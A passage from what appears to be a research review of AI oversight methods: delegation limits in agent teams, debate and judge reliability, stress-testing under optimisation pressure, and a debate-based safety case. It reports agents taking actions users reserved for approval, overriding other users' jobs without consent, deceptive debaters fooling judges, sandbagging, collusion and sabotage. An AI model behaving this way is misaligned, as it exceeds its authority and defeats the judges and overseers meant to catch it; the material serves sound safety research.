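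Several obvious fixes were unreliable. Having a dedicated reviewer, another coder or the manager review each coder's work did not close the gap, even when the prompt told reviewers to consider the safety of the whole system. Telling all eight coders that they were personally responsible for safety did not reliably work, and neither did requiring them to report concerns to the manager. A group chat raised the team's detection rate by 54 points with Mythos Preview but lowered it by 3 with Opus 4.6.

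Naming one coder as safety lead, responsible for the finished system and able to change any file, worked better. The researchers also had the manager write a safety specification before dividing up the work. Using both measures was most reliable. The table gives average gains over the ordinary team in percentage points. The last column shows how much of each gain remains after a statistical adjustment for whether anyone tested the program, found the harm and tried to fix it.

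| Change | Gain in sepsis cases caught | Gain left after adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Group chat | 12.5 | 3.2 |
| Safety lead | 26.4 | 6.4 |
| Safety specification | 15.2 | 14.4 |
| Safety lead and specification | 31.8 | 12.0 |
| One agent instead of a team | 24.1 | 3.9 |

Most of the lead's effect disappears after the adjustment, as we would expect if the lead works by getting somebody to test and repair the program. The specification's effect hardly changes. The specification seems to make each coder more cautious within its own module, which explains why the two measures work well together.

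This explanation is less certain than the gains. The researchers assigned the team structures at random but only observed who tested and repaired the program. The model that labelled these behaviours also had access to each run's final result, which could have influenced its labels, although it had to quote evidence for them. On the news task, the same behaviours accounted for only 16% of the gap between team and single agent. The safety lead alone added just 1.5 points there, compared with 8.5 for the lead and specification together.

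A third set of tasks, writing consulting proposals, gave some support to the same remedy. With Opus 4.1, adding an ethics lead outside the normal chain of command produced proposals that scored higher on ethics than a single agent's. However, such a lead would not fit into low-bandwidth oversight.

### Agents that serve different people

The agents in those teams shared one goal. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied agents that work for different users and draw on the same resource. It compared a single agent that served every user, which it calls a coordinator, with a team that had one agent per user. The 77 scenarios covered four settings: a shared computing budget, a queue for merging code changes before a release, a clinic's calendar, and group orders or bookings.

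Teams did worse than coordinators in every setting, even when their agents could exchange messages. The table shows results for Claude Opus 5. The first two rows give the share of the best achievable value. The clinic row shows how often an urgent patient got an appointment in time and the patient who lost that slot got a new one.

| Setting | One agent for all | One agent per user | Team with the best remedy |
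|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64% | 30% | Above the coordinator for 4 and 8 users, but not for 16 |
| Merge queue | 92% | 81% | 97% |
| Clinic | 84% | 71% | 95% |

Larger teams had a participation problem on the shared budget. As teams grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of agents that ever did anything fell from 66% to 10% for Claude Sonnet 5 and from 82% to 25% for GPT-5.6-sol. Adding a lead that ranked everyone's jobs by value helped. In the merge queue, Opus 5 agents did about as well without a lead once they knew the release manager's order of priorities, while Sonnet 5 agents also needed an instruction to drop the last change on the list. Clinic agents had often offered urgent patients a later date or a waiting list, and improved when told not to. (The coordinators in these comparisons had only their original instructions, so the last column doesn't show that teams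 are better.)

In the group orders, one user would make a particular request, such as ordering only a side dish, and the coordinator honoured it about twice as often as the team did. The request nearly always reached the agent that placed the order, but in a third to a half of cases that agent ordered before reading it. When Paliskara and colleagues reran failed Opus 5 episodes without any change, the agents honoured the request in 46% of them. Putting one agent in charge by letting only a lead check out hardly helped, at 47%, while blocking checkout until the agent had read all its messages raised the rate to 73%. Giving an agent authority does little if it lacks the relevant information, but a simple software rule can ensure that it reads that information first.

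### Limits on authority and depth

Proposals from 2026 would build such rules into every hand-over. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) warn that agents tend to carry out any instruction that breaks no explicit rule, so a small misunderstanding can pass unchallenged from one agent to the next. They suggest delegating a task only if someone can verify its result precisely, and splitting it further otherwise. An agent that delegates would pass on only the permissions that the subtask needs, then sign a report on how the work went. The paper presents a framework without experiments. Its verification rule also gives little help with tasks that cannot be split into checkable parts, the tasks that most need scalable oversight.

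Other proposals define the limits more exactly. *DelegateGuard* (2026) requires a child agent's purpose, data, permitted operations and destinations to fall within its parent's. The number of further hand-overs allowed must also shrink each time, so the chain has to end. An agent summarising a confidential contract could let a formatting agent send the summary to the user, but couldn't add an outside website as a destination. *Bounded Agents* (2026) sets ceilings for a whole session, including on irreversible effects and computing cost, and these can only decrease along the chain. The surrounding software keeps count, so the agents can't renegotiate the limits.

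*AGENTCAP* (2026) adds a signature at each hand-over and checks the chain back to its origin before accepting it. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) includes permissions that expire and permissions that need approval from several parties. The common idea is that authority should narrow at each step and leave a record. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes this as an intuition shared by a few early sources, not a settled consensus.

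In *MasDrift*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this idea directly by building 600 office tasks in which the user asks for preparatory work and reserves some actions for later approval. For example, an agent might have to draft a referral letter without faxing it, even though it has a fax tool. Nobody attacks the system, so any violation comes from the way the agents divide and describe the work.

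Single agents took a reserved action in at most 1% of tasks. In teams with supervisors, this rate, averaged over five models, rose from 2.7% with one level of supervision to 19.8% with three. The extra levels raised task completion by only 4.6 percentage points. Networks of equal agents took reserved actions in less than 1% of tasks, even with as many workers as the deepest hierarchy. However, they completed about 86% of tasks, compared with 97% for hierarchies.

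The experiment can't isolate the effect of depth, even though its figures seem to support a cap, because the deeper hierarchies also had more agents, hand-overs and tool calls. In more than 70% of the cases where the user's restriction was lost, it was lost at the first hand-over, which a depth cap would still allow. Deeper hierarchies mainly gave agents more chances to act after the restriction was lost.

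The researchers then compared two defences. The first passed a list of permissions down the chain, and each agent could narrow the list but never widen it. This stopped every reserved action, but it also blocked up to 54.5% of the necessary tool calls and cut completion by as much as 36.3 points, because delegating agents could not foresee which permissions later work would need and removed too many. The second defence checked every call against rules that a separate agent had derived from the user's original request. It reduced violations in every combination of models but did not eliminate them. It blocked at most 3.5% of necessary calls and changed completion by no more than 4.5 points.

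Narrowing permissions therefore guarantees that authority won't grow, but someone still has to decide how much of it to pass on, and the agents did this badly. The original request is a better reference point because no hand-over can distort it. However, the experiment automatically approved every call for which the defence asked the user's permission. A real user might refuse some, which would prevent more violations but could also slow the work.

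A safe lead model does not guarantee a safe team either. In hierarchies made up entirely of GPT-5.6 Sol, agents took reserved actions in 1% of tasks on average, even though their instructions often omitted the restriction. Teams of the smaller GPT-5.4 Nano did so in about 9%. When Sol led and Nano did the work, the rate was 25%, higher than in teams of either model alone. The faults in how Sol delegated had apparently been hidden in the all-Sol teams because the agents at the last step still held back from reserved actions.

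### What this means for training

None of these experiments trained the agents, so they show how existing models behave in chains and teams but not what they would learn from recursive delegation. Training might fix some of the faults. An agent rewarded for the success of a whole task could learn to test the finished product or to write clearer instructions.

The bonus that Gandhi and colleagues use, however, rewards an agent for its children's success but not for its parent's. Suppose a sub-agent notices a fault outside its subtask, and repairing it would lower its own score from 1 to 0.8 but make the whole project succeed instead of fail. With two sub-agents and a bonus weight of 0.4, the parent's reward would rise by 0.96, while the sub-agent would lose 0.2. Training would discourage the repair unless the parent learned to assign it as a subtask. Srinivasan and colleagues found the same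 narrow focus in teams without such training.

Rewarding everyone for the group's result would remove that problem but could teach agents to override one another. When agents shared a computing budget, those built on GPT and Qwen models often stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent, and episodes with such interference usually had higher group scores than episodes of the same scenario without it. Likewise, a reward for completed office tasks would favour deep hierarchies over networks of equals, even though the hierarchies took reserved actions at a far higher rate.

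Training could also weaken the remedies. If the safety lead's approval counted towards the reward, the lead would become another judge that the agents could learn to fool, and it might share their weights. A permission check outside the reward is less exposed to this problem, but a blocked call still makes the task harder to finish, so agents would have a reason to learn which descriptions of a forbidden action get through.

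## How to test a scheme under rising optimisation pressure

A constraint that works on an untrained model may fail once training has reinforced ways around it. Training runs are expensive, and cheaper tests can rule out many schemes beforehand. A developer can first check whether the critic can help the judge at all, then select the most persuasive outputs from a large sample to see what happens as the pressure to win rises. A scheme that passes both tests still needs monitoring during training.

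### Can this critic help this judge?

Elasky and colleagues studied when debate helps a judge, without training the players. A proposer solved a problem, a critic was free to agree or disagree, and a weaker judge marked the solution right or wrong. The tasks were 976 competitive-programming problems and the 120 puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver infers a rule from pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid.

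They scored judges by macro-F1. For wrong answers, let a hit be a wrong answer that the judge rejects, a false alarm a right answer that it rejects, and a miss a wrong answer that it accepts. Then

F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses)

The same formula applies to right answers, with accepting and rejecting swapped, and macro-F1 is the average of the two results. If 60% of answers are right, a judge that accepts everything is 60% accurate but has a macro-F1 of 0.38.

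The table compares debate with open consultancy, which has no critic. The scores come from *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a post by the same researchers. The last two columns show how often the judge worked through the evidence for itself before reaching a correct verdict.

| Task | Debater / judge | Macro-F1, consultancy | Macro-F1, debate | Judge checks, consultancy | Judge checks, debate |
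|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 0.69 | 0.83 | 99% | 98% |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | 0.77 | 0.91 | 88% | 91% |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | 0.62 | 0.77 | 100% | 100% |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 0.78 | 0.79 | 82% | 31% |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.74 | 0.74 | 67% | 53% |

Debate helped in the top three pairings, where the critic was clearly better at telling right answers from wrong ones than the judge was when reading the solution alone. In the bottom two, the critic had almost no advantage. A more obvious predictor, whether the debater is better at checking solutions than at producing them, failed because this was true of every debater, including in the two pairings where debate made no difference.

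The judge also has to check what the critic says. One programming problem asked for a tree with *n* nodes whose subtree sizes add up to a given total. The smallest possible total is 2*n* − 1, but the proposer's program rejected only totals below *n*. Without a critic, the judge reran the sample inputs and approved the program. When a critic pointed out the true minimum, the judge built a new test case and rejected the program. In another debate, a critic told the gpt-oss judge that a program failed when the input was zero. The judge wrongly said the program had a special case for zero and accepted it with 99% confidence.

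Elasky and colleagues therefore recommend testing for both conditions before relying on debate. Their evidence can't separate the two conditions, because both failed in the same two pairings. There were only five pairings, so both conditions might also be signs of more capable models in general.

The later post casts doubt on the second condition. The researchers now suspect that judges often just copy the critic. On code, the Qwen3.5-35B judge had a recall (roughly, the share of answers it judged correctly) of 0.88 when the critic was right and 0.47 when the critic was wrong. Yet this judge had seemed to check the evidence in nearly all its correct verdicts. Some of the difference probably arises because critics make mistakes on harder problems. To remove that effect, a tester could show the judge each solution twice, once with a sound critique and once with a false one, and count how often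 the verdict changes.

Copying matters because these critics were not rewarded for winning. A judge that copies an honest critic does well in such a check, but it has no defence once training rewards the critic for getting solutions rejected. A developer should therefore repeat the check during training.

### How the comparison can mislead

The apparent benefit of debate depends on what it is compared with. On mathematics problems added in the later post, the gpt-oss judge scored 0.68 with consultancy and 0.75 with debate, but it also scored 0.75 when it read only the solution, so debate only avoided the harm done by one-sided advocacy. The post reports gains over consultancy in five of eight combinations of task and models. Debate beat a judge that reads only the solution, the usual alternative in RLAIF, by more than one point in only four of the eight.

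The judge's prompt can also exaggerate the benefit. In the larger Qwen pairing, the original prompt told the judge to distrust the proposer's defence and construct its own test cases, and the judge sometimes invented failures. Elasky and colleagues tried a simpler prompt and a judge as large as the debaters:

| Judge and prompt | Lead of debate over consultancy, in points of macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Original judge, original prompt | 14.0 |
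| Original judge, simpler prompt | 7.3 |
| Larger judge, original prompt | 3.3 |
| Larger judge, simpler prompt | 1.9 (could be chance) |

Debate's score barely changed across the four versions, while consultancy's rose. The simpler prompt lowered the gpt-oss judge's score in every format, so it is not always better. A useful check therefore needs the exact judge and prompt the developer plans to use in training.

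The choice of measure also matters. A researcher commenting on the post pointed out that macro-F1 favours judges who divide their verdicts evenly. If half the answers are right, a judge that guesses at random scores 0.50 by accepting half of them and about 0.40 by accepting 90%. Elasky and colleagues repeated the analysis with a measure that gives all random judges zero, and the five gains remained significant. The Matthews correlation coefficient also gives random judges zero.

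Faulty answer keys can reverse a result. In earlier experiments on BigCodeBench, a collection of 1,140 Python tasks, debate seemed to raise the judge's rate of false acceptance from 30% to 90%. Elasky and colleagues traced this to the tasks and found at least one problem in 57% of them. One task asked for a series with one value for each day in a range, including both end dates. A range from 1 to 10 January needs ten values, but the test accepted only nine, so a judge that approved the sensible solution was marked wrong. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues) provides annotated errors for this kind of research, which would let a tester check whether a critic has found the actual mistake.

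A developer who plans to use human judges should test the scheme with human judges. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued assigned sides on little-known developments in science and technology. Human judges picked the true statement 41.3% of the time before reading a debate and 57.6% afterwards. Consultancy did not improve their accuracy. Among the AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance. A developer who tested only Claude Sonnet 4 as a substitute for people would have wrongly concluded that debate doesn't help human judges.

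The human result is still modest, because guessing between two statements gives 50%. Weighted voting among several people did better, raising accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. No method of combining AI judges significantly improved accuracy, however many judges took part. When similar models deliberated, judges in a correct minority abandoned the right answer more often than judges in a mistaken minority adopted it. Adding copies of a weak judge is therefore not a reliable way to improve accuracy.

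### Earlier attempts to raise the pressure

The best-known experiments of 2024 measured whether debate improves a judge's verdicts. In one, Khan and colleagues had models debate questions about a text that the judge could not read. The judge became more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive, according to Carro and colleagues. Kenton and colleagues tested a wider range of tasks that year. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), debate did not significantly outperform asking the judge directly when the judge had the same information as the debaters. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* added training for the debaters, which improved the judge's accuracy by about 4%.

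None of these studies showed whether pressure to win makes a model's own answers more accurate. They used multiple-choice questions and measured the judge's accuracy, which matters in training only as a means of improving the proposer.

Reedi, Gaven and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization*, raised the pressure by evolving the debaters' instructions. They began with 35 prompts in seven families, such as rationality, emotional appeal and deception. In each of 20 generations, the prompts competed in debates, the researchers dropped the worse half of each family, and a model wrote variations on the survivors. (One family evolved in the opposite direction, to preserve bad debaters for comparison.) In a parallel set of runs, they changed only the goal, rating pairs of prompts on how well they helped the judge find the right answer, so any difference in results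 came from that change.

Prompts selected for persuasion did about as well as those selected for truth, or better, on new questions, and their performance dropped less between old questions and new ones. In one run, prompts' ratings also correlated strongly with the judge's accuracy (0.89). This is weak evidence that ratings track truth, because the run had only ten questions and the correlation covered every family, including the deliberately bad debaters. Including them can produce a high correlation even if the best debaters' ratings are only weakly related to truth. In a larger run, rational arguments led for most of the 20 generations, but deception overtook them in the last two, so a test that stopped at generation 17 would have missed the change.

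### Nested best-of-n

Arcadia Alignment designed a test that raises the pressure on each player separately and measures the accuracy of the proposer's answers. It builds a tree of possible debates about each question:

1. The proposer writes 50 solutions.
2. The critic writes 50 critiques of each solution. In the longest version, the proposer also writes 20 rebuttals to each critique.
3. A judge reads each complete debate and answers yes or no to whether the solution is correct. The debate's score is the probability that the judge gives to "yes", as a share of the total for "yes" and "no".
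4. Among the rebuttals to a critique, selection favours high scores, since the proposer wants to win.
5. Among the critiques of a solution, selection favours low scores. This inner minimum gives the solution's expected score against strong criticism.
6. Among the solutions, selection favours those whose expected score remains highest. This is the outer maximum.
7. An answer key shows how often the selected solution is correct.

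The selection at each level uses best-of-n. Rank the *N* items in a pool by score, so that the highest has rank *N*, and draw *n* of them at random, allowing repeats. The chance that the best item drawn has rank *r* is

P(r) = (r/N)ⁿ − ((r − 1)/N)ⁿ

The first term is the chance that every draw has rank *r* or lower. The second is the chance that every draw ranks below *r*. Subtracting the second from the first gives the chance that the highest draw has rank *r*. For *N* = 10 and *n* = 5, the chance that the top item is drawn at least once is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%.

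| Item in a pool of 10 | n = 1 | n = 5 | n = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest score | 10% | 41% | 88% |
| Second | 10% | 26% | 11% |
| Third | 10% | 16% | 1% |
| Fourth | 10% | 9% | 0.1% |
| The other six together | 60% | 8% | under 0.1% |

For the critic, the ranking is reversed, so the lowest score has rank *N*. Because the formula gives exact chances, the researchers can change *n* for one player without generating anything new.

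Optimising the critic should help most when the critic can find a flaw but rarely does. Suppose a correct solution scores 0.65 whatever the critic says, while a wrong one scores 0.20 after a critique that finds its flaw and 0.85 after any other. If half of all critiques find the flaw, the wrong solution averages 0.53, so a random critique is enough on average to put the correct one ahead. If only one critique in ten finds it, the wrong solution averages 0.79 and beats the correct one. Selecting the best of ten critiques then lowers that average to 0.43, which puts the correct solution ahead again.

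### Results on code, puzzles and proofs

Arcadia Alignment used 28 questions from three sources: LiveCodeBench (programming), ARC-AGI-1 (grid puzzles) and miniF2F (theorems to prove in Lean, a language whose proofs a computer can check). In the main experiments, Claude Sonnet 4.6 played both sides before a weaker judge, Qwen3.6-35B. The researchers chose questions that Sonnet usually got wrong but sometimes got right, so that there were both right and wrong answers to select from.

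With no critic, stronger selection raised the proposer's win rate on the programming questions but lowered its accuracy, which is the pattern of judge hacking. On the puzzles, the same selection raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points. A judge's weaknesses may therefore show up on one kind of task but not another.

Adding a critic reduced judge hacking on both code and proofs. A rebuttal raised accuracy further on code and puzzles but lowered it on proofs, where the proposer's win rate went up. To find out whether debate helped only because it used more text, the researchers gave a lone proposer as many extra thinking tokens as the longest debate used. Debate still did better on code and puzzles, but the extra thinking helped more on proofs.

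Selecting stronger critiques or stronger rebuttals made almost no difference to average accuracy in any of the three domains. A small effect is still possible, because stronger selection relies on fewer items from the pool, which makes the estimates noisier. The effect also varied between individual programming questions. On five, selection favoured critiques that contained a working numerical counterexample, and accuracy improved. On another, even the strongest critiques contained no working counterexample, and selection made accuracy worse.

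Extra critiques can help by averaging out chance differences in the judge's scores, or by including a critique strong enough to expose a flaw. A follow-up analysis attributed most of the benefit to averaging. Choosing the most damaging critique gave a further benefit mainly on code, in debates with a rebuttal. For a developer who wants to check finished answers, averaging the judge's score over several ordinary critiques may be a better use of resources than training a critic to win. The result does not settle whether to train the critic alongside the proposer, because a fixed critic would face a more difficult opponent in training than it did in this test.

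### What selection cannot show

The full tree takes about 52,500 calls to the debating model for each question. These cost roughly $500, and the judge adds $3, so 28 questions cost about $14,000. Adding another turn with 20 replies at the end of every branch would multiply the number of calls by about 20, so the method suits short debates.

Best-of-n also applies much less pressure than training can, because it can't make any output more than *n* times as likely as before. If one solution in 10,000 contains a trick that always fools the judge, best-of-20 will select it at most 0.2% of the time. Training has no such limit, and when Kenton and colleagues trained a proposer without a critic, its accuracy eventually fell while its reward kept rising. A model in training can also learn a trick on one question and use it on all the others, whereas best-of-n treats each question separately.

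Other differences affect the debates themselves. Arcadia Alignment turned off the debaters' private reasoning to save money. Critics often announced and withdrew several supposed flaws before finding a real one, which gave the judge reason to distrust the critics. The judge gave a one-word answer without reasoning, because the method needs scores that rarely tie. Letting the judge reason made little difference on the programming questions, except that results improved when there was no critic.

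Arcadia Alignment considers passing this test necessary but not sufficient. The curve's direction may be more informative than its height, because earlier research found that reward and true quality were related in a similar way under best-of-n and reinforcement learning, but reinforcement learning went further along the curve. Some of the curves with a critic were starting to bend downwards at the highest settings. A developer who saw this would have reason to expect accuracy to fall during training, even though it was still above its starting point.

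### A design for the full test

A full test needs tasks that resemble the intended use and have a reliable answer key. The developer uses the key only to measure results, not for training. The test then raises the pressure in stages, first with best-of-n or quantilisers and then through saved checkpoints of a training run. It should go well past the amount of training planned for actual use, because problems can appear late, as deceptive prompts did in the experiment by Reedi and colleagues.

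At each stage, the developer compares the complete scheme with versions that lack one constraint. For debate, one version might drop the word limit, another the rebuttal and a third the critic. Everything else must stay the same, including the learning rate, the number of updates and the tokens available for thinking. The developer should also try removing two constraints at once, because both can prevent the same problem. If a word limit and a rebuttal each prevent bluffing, for example, removing only one will seem harmless.

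The developer should track accuracy alongside the win rate, and record how often the judge accepts wrong answers and how often it rejects right ones. Wells and colleagues trained a critic that learned to condemn everything, and a single score can hide this kind of failure.

Measuring these error rates requires large samples. Reliably telling a false acceptance rate of 20% from one of 25% takes about 1,100 wrong answers at each stage. If the proposer is right 90% of the time, that means marking about 11,000 answers per stage. Small pilot studies can detect a collapse in the scheme's performance, but they have too few wrong answers to detect a gradual decline.

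Matches between early and late checkpoints show which player is improving and how. If a late critic beats an early proposer more often than an early critic did, it has become better at exposing flaws if the extra wins come on wrong answers, and better at misleading the judge if they come on right ones. The same comparison works for a late proposer against an early critic, where extra wins on wrong answers are the warning sign.

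Where no answer key exists, the developer can use a stronger judge that has no part in training. This judge needs testing too, because Liu, Yu and colleagues showed that outputs optimised against one judge can also fool others. The developer can mix in questions with known answers and check that the judge's error rates stay the same at every stage, especially the last. Human experts should examine outputs from the most heavily optimised models as well as the starting model.

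### What would count against a constraint

Before the test, the developer should decide which results would lead them to abandon or change a constraint. Otherwise, they can easily explain away a bad result by blaming the prompts or settings. The table lists the most informative outcomes.

| Result as pressure rises | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| Win rate rises and accuracy falls with the constraint in place | The constraint does not hold at this pressure |
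| The judge rejects more right answers but no more wrong ones | The critic is misleading the judge |
| Accuracy falls equally with and without the constraint | The constraint gives no protection |
| Accuracy holds equally with and without the constraint | The pressure is too low to test it, or the constraint is unnecessary |
| The benefit disappears when the other run gets the same learning rate, thinking tokens or prompt | Something other than the constraint produced the benefit |

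The runs by Kenton and colleagues, for example, support the word limit, because accuracy collapsed without a limit and held steady with one. Evidence against the limit would be a judge that, after more training or with a more capable critic, began to reject right answers about as often as wrong ones while every critique stayed under 150 words.

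## Conditions outside the game: exploration, low stakes and sound human input

A debate scheme can pass tests of its rules and still produce an unsafe system. Training may not fully produce the behaviour the rules reward, people's judgements may be unsound, and even rare mistakes may be disastrous once the system is deployed. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) sets out what a developer would have to show about each of these risks. Most of the researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body. They call the argument a sketch because some of the evidence it needs does not exist yet.

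### The safety case, claim by claim

The sketch concerns a slightly superhuman model that does AI research inside an AI company. One copy answers questions from staff but cannot run code. Another works in a data centre with no outside connection. Staff send it a question, and after perhaps 12 hours it returns something like a research paper that would have taken people one or two weeks. Staff then reset the data centre. The main danger in the sketch is sabotage, such as a paper with invented results.

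Buhl and colleagues argue for four claims:

1. Training has taught the model to play the debate game about as well as possible.
2. A model that plays that well gives correct answers in all but a small fraction of cases.
3. Continued training keeps the error rate low while the system is in use.
4. The setting can absorb the remaining errors.

The table breaks these down into the steps that need support.

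| Step | Proposed support | Status in the sketch |
|---|---|---|
| Affordable models can play the game nearly perfectly | Mathematical proof | Left to theory |
| Training has settled | Rewards level off and outputs look sensible | Measurable |
| Training has settled on the best play available | Exploration guarantees | Open |
| Debate gives nearly the same answers as a full examination of every argument | Proof about the rules | Argued, with a proof expected |
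| A full examination would give true answers | Theory, and trials with human judges | Assumed |
| Small errors do not change the result | None yet | Open |
| The error rate stays low in use | Continued training | Argued |
| The setting tolerates the remaining errors | Analysis of possible attacks | Argued in outline |

The corrected theorem for prover-estimator debate supplied much of the missing mathematics in 2026, but it still assumes that small errors don't change the result, and it doesn't show that training would find the equilibrium. Practical results are further behind. In the Google DeepMind study, the proposer still got about a quarter of the held-out problems wrong after debate training.

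### Has training tried everything that pays?

The first claim requires a global equilibrium, at which neither player could earn more with any other policy. A levelling reward curve shows only that training has stopped finding improvements, and a better strategy may exist but be rare. If it would turn up once in a million attempts and training makes 100,000, there is a 90% chance that the model never tries it. A model might also hold back deliberately, and Brown, Kirch and colleagues found that training corrects this more slowly when judges are weak or debates are long.

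An exploration guarantee is evidence that no untried strategy would earn much more reward. If the reward is also trustworthy, developers would not need to define or detect scheming. The guarantee would also be evidence against collusion between the debaters. A critic that keeps quiet about a flaw would have earned more reward by pointing it out, so a thorough check for better strategies should reveal the silence.

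Nobody knows how to get such a guarantee, and Buhl and colleagues call this a major gap. One of their ideas is to freeze the proposer and train the critic further. If the proposer's reward hardly falls, its play was probably already strong. Another is to draw many samples from a trusted model and estimate how much reward a wider search would bring. They expect developers will also need new methods for examining how a model works internally.

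In a discussion of UK AISI's summary of the sketch, one researcher objected that a complete guarantee would be nearly as hard to achieve as alignment itself. For example, a model might know a password that would earn it a high reward if revealed. Trial and error would never produce the password, so the guarantee would have to ensure that the model volunteers whatever it knows that people can check. The researcher also expected debaters to keep improving with more training, so there would be no clear point at which they had explored enough. These are strong objections to a worst-case guarantee. A developer who needs only a low average error rate might manage with a weaker guarantee, but still has to show how much weaker it can be.

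Exploration guarantees also conflict with limits on optimisation. When the reward is faulty, a model that explores more finds more ways to exploit it. Early stopping and quantilisers keep a model away from the highest-scoring play because the judge's worst errors may occur there. This safety case requires training to reach that play, so a developer who relies on early stopping cannot use the equilibrium argument and needs separate evidence that the partly trained model is safe.

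### Low stakes and high stakes

Even a successful debate scheme bounds only the average error rate, so its safety depends on how much harm a few errors can do. Christiano's *Low stakes alignment* (2021) defines a setting as low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions, and only the average over a long period matters. That period must be much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain the system. In a high-stakes setting, one decision or a handful can cause serious and irreversible harm.

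Consider a system that errs once in 1,000 actions and takes 10,000 actions. It will make about ten errors. If each one spoils an experiment that staff can repeat in a day, the cost is ten days' work. If any one error would be fatal, the chance of disaster is

1 − 0.999^10,000 ≈ 99.995%

Reducing that chance to 1% would require an error rate of about one in a million. To demonstrate that rate with the usual 95% confidence, a developer would need to test about three million actions in a row without an error.

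The research agent falls between these cases, because Buhl and colleagues argue that effective sabotage would take several bad actions. If sabotage took 30 bad actions, and errors occurred independently at an average rate of one in 1,000, the chance of 30 or more among 10,000 actions would be about one in four million. A model with harmful aims would not spread its errors so evenly. Over 1,000 such runs, the same average rate allows 10,000 errors, enough to make every action in one run bad. The sketch therefore depends on frequent retraining, and on resets that stop the agent from coordinating across runs.

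Christiano's formal definition shows why the speed of retraining matters. Let *d* be the most damage one decision can do, *k* the number of decisions before new data affects the model, and *T* the total number of decisions. With a perfect reward, the goal is for the loss compared with an aligned system to grow no faster than

*d* × *k* × √*T*

The worst possible loss is *d* × *T*, so as a share of that worst case the bound is *k*/√*T*. Leaving constant factors aside, a system with *k* = 10 could lose 10% after 10,000 decisions and 1% after a million. Debate gives an imperfect reward, so Buhl and colleagues add a term, *d* × *e* × *T*, where *e* is the error rate left after training. As a share of the worst case, this term is *e*, which doesn't shrink as the system makes more decisions. Mathematicians have proved bounds like *k*/√*T* for simpler learning problems, but for neural networks Christiano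 offers only an informal argument.

In the sketch, training continues while the system is in use, so debaters argue over every answer and action, and the verdicts set the reward for retraining. The safety case therefore needs a judge that stays reliable for as long as the system operates. Before staff use a finished paper, a version of the model also debates it several times, and the paper must pass every time. Kenton and colleagues, by contrast, plan to keep only the proposer's first answer once training ends.

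A low-stakes setting can still be dangerous. Christiano imagines a world with so many safeguards that every large change takes thousands of small steps. Things could go badly wrong a little at a time if people understood none of the steps. Retraining wouldn't help, because the reward would never reflect the harm.

One of the sketch's creators said in the online discussion that its weakest part is the claim about low stakes. The limits on the setting depend on the people and software that enforce them, so they could fail if the agent persuaded staff to relax the restrictions or interfered with the retraining inside the data centre.

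Buhl and colleagues accept that the most dangerous superhuman systems will probably not be low-stakes, and tentatively suggest ways to handle that case. One is for the system to propose many candidate actions and apply debate to them before carrying any out. If each candidate had an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of being bad, three candidates would all be bad only once in a billion times. But candidates from one model tend to share mistakes, and some process still has to pick a good one.

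They also hope that the tools for exploration guarantees would reveal the situations in which a model would behave badly, so that developers could train on them in advance. They further hope that people miss mild errors more often than severe ones, so that the errors left after training would do little harm. That seems plausible for honest mistakes, but a hostile model would look for severe harms that people fail to recognise.

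### Errors that judges share

The claim that good play leads to correct answers relies on an imaginary procedure in which every possible argument and counterargument is written out and human judges assess every line of debate at its end. A real debate shortens this procedure by following a single line.

Geoffrey Irving, who worked on the sketch, divides the safety of debate into two questions. The first is whether this procedure's answers would be safe, even with small disturbances. The second is whether debate training produces a model that gives one of those slightly disturbed sets of answers. Most of the theory, and most constraints on the players, address the second question. But training a model to match the full procedure perfectly doesn't help if the procedure itself gives unsafe answers.

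The procedure could fail even with honest judges. Some truths, such as an experienced researcher's sense that a project is unpromising, may have no step-by-step argument. A false conclusion might also pass because a word changes meaning between branches of the argument. In one branch, "honest" could mean that a model never states a falsehood, and in another, that it never misleads. A judge who sees only one branch would not notice the switch. Cross-examination can expose it, but prover-estimator debate has no rule against it.

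Human error is the larger concern, and its effect depends on whether the errors are random or systematic. Suppose 101 people vote on a question and each has an independent 40% chance of being wrong. The majority will be wrong only about 2% of the time. If a common misconception raises each person's chance of error to 60%, the majority will be wrong about 98% of the time. Adding judges therefore makes the majority more reliable when errors are random, but less reliable when most people share the same misconception. Repeatedly checking a finished paper has the same weakness, because a paper that exploits a shared mistake may pass every check.

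Debate training makes this worse because debaters can learn to steer the argument towards questions that people get wrong. Lechner and colleagues' result about faulty verdicts is a further concern, because an unreliable judge can reduce accuracy far more than one would expect from its error rate. The sketch also uses a model that imitates human judges, which could introduce further systematic errors.

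UK AISI's *dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* offers a partial remedy. It assumes that people are wrong on at most a small share of questions, say 1%, but that nobody knows which ones. The critic may then overrule human answers on at most 1% of questions. If both players have unlimited computing power, the proposer can win only with an argument that would hold up no matter which 1% of human answers were wrong.

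A full list of overruled questions would be far too long to write down, so the critic commits to its choices as follows:

1. After the main question appears, a program saves a copy of the critic.
2. For any question to a human judge, this copy says whether to overrule the answer. It restarts from the same saved state each time, so its choices can't change during the debate.
3. The program samples questions to confirm that the copy overrules no more than 1% of them.
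4. The debate begins, and the critic supplies its own answer wherever the copy would overrule the human.

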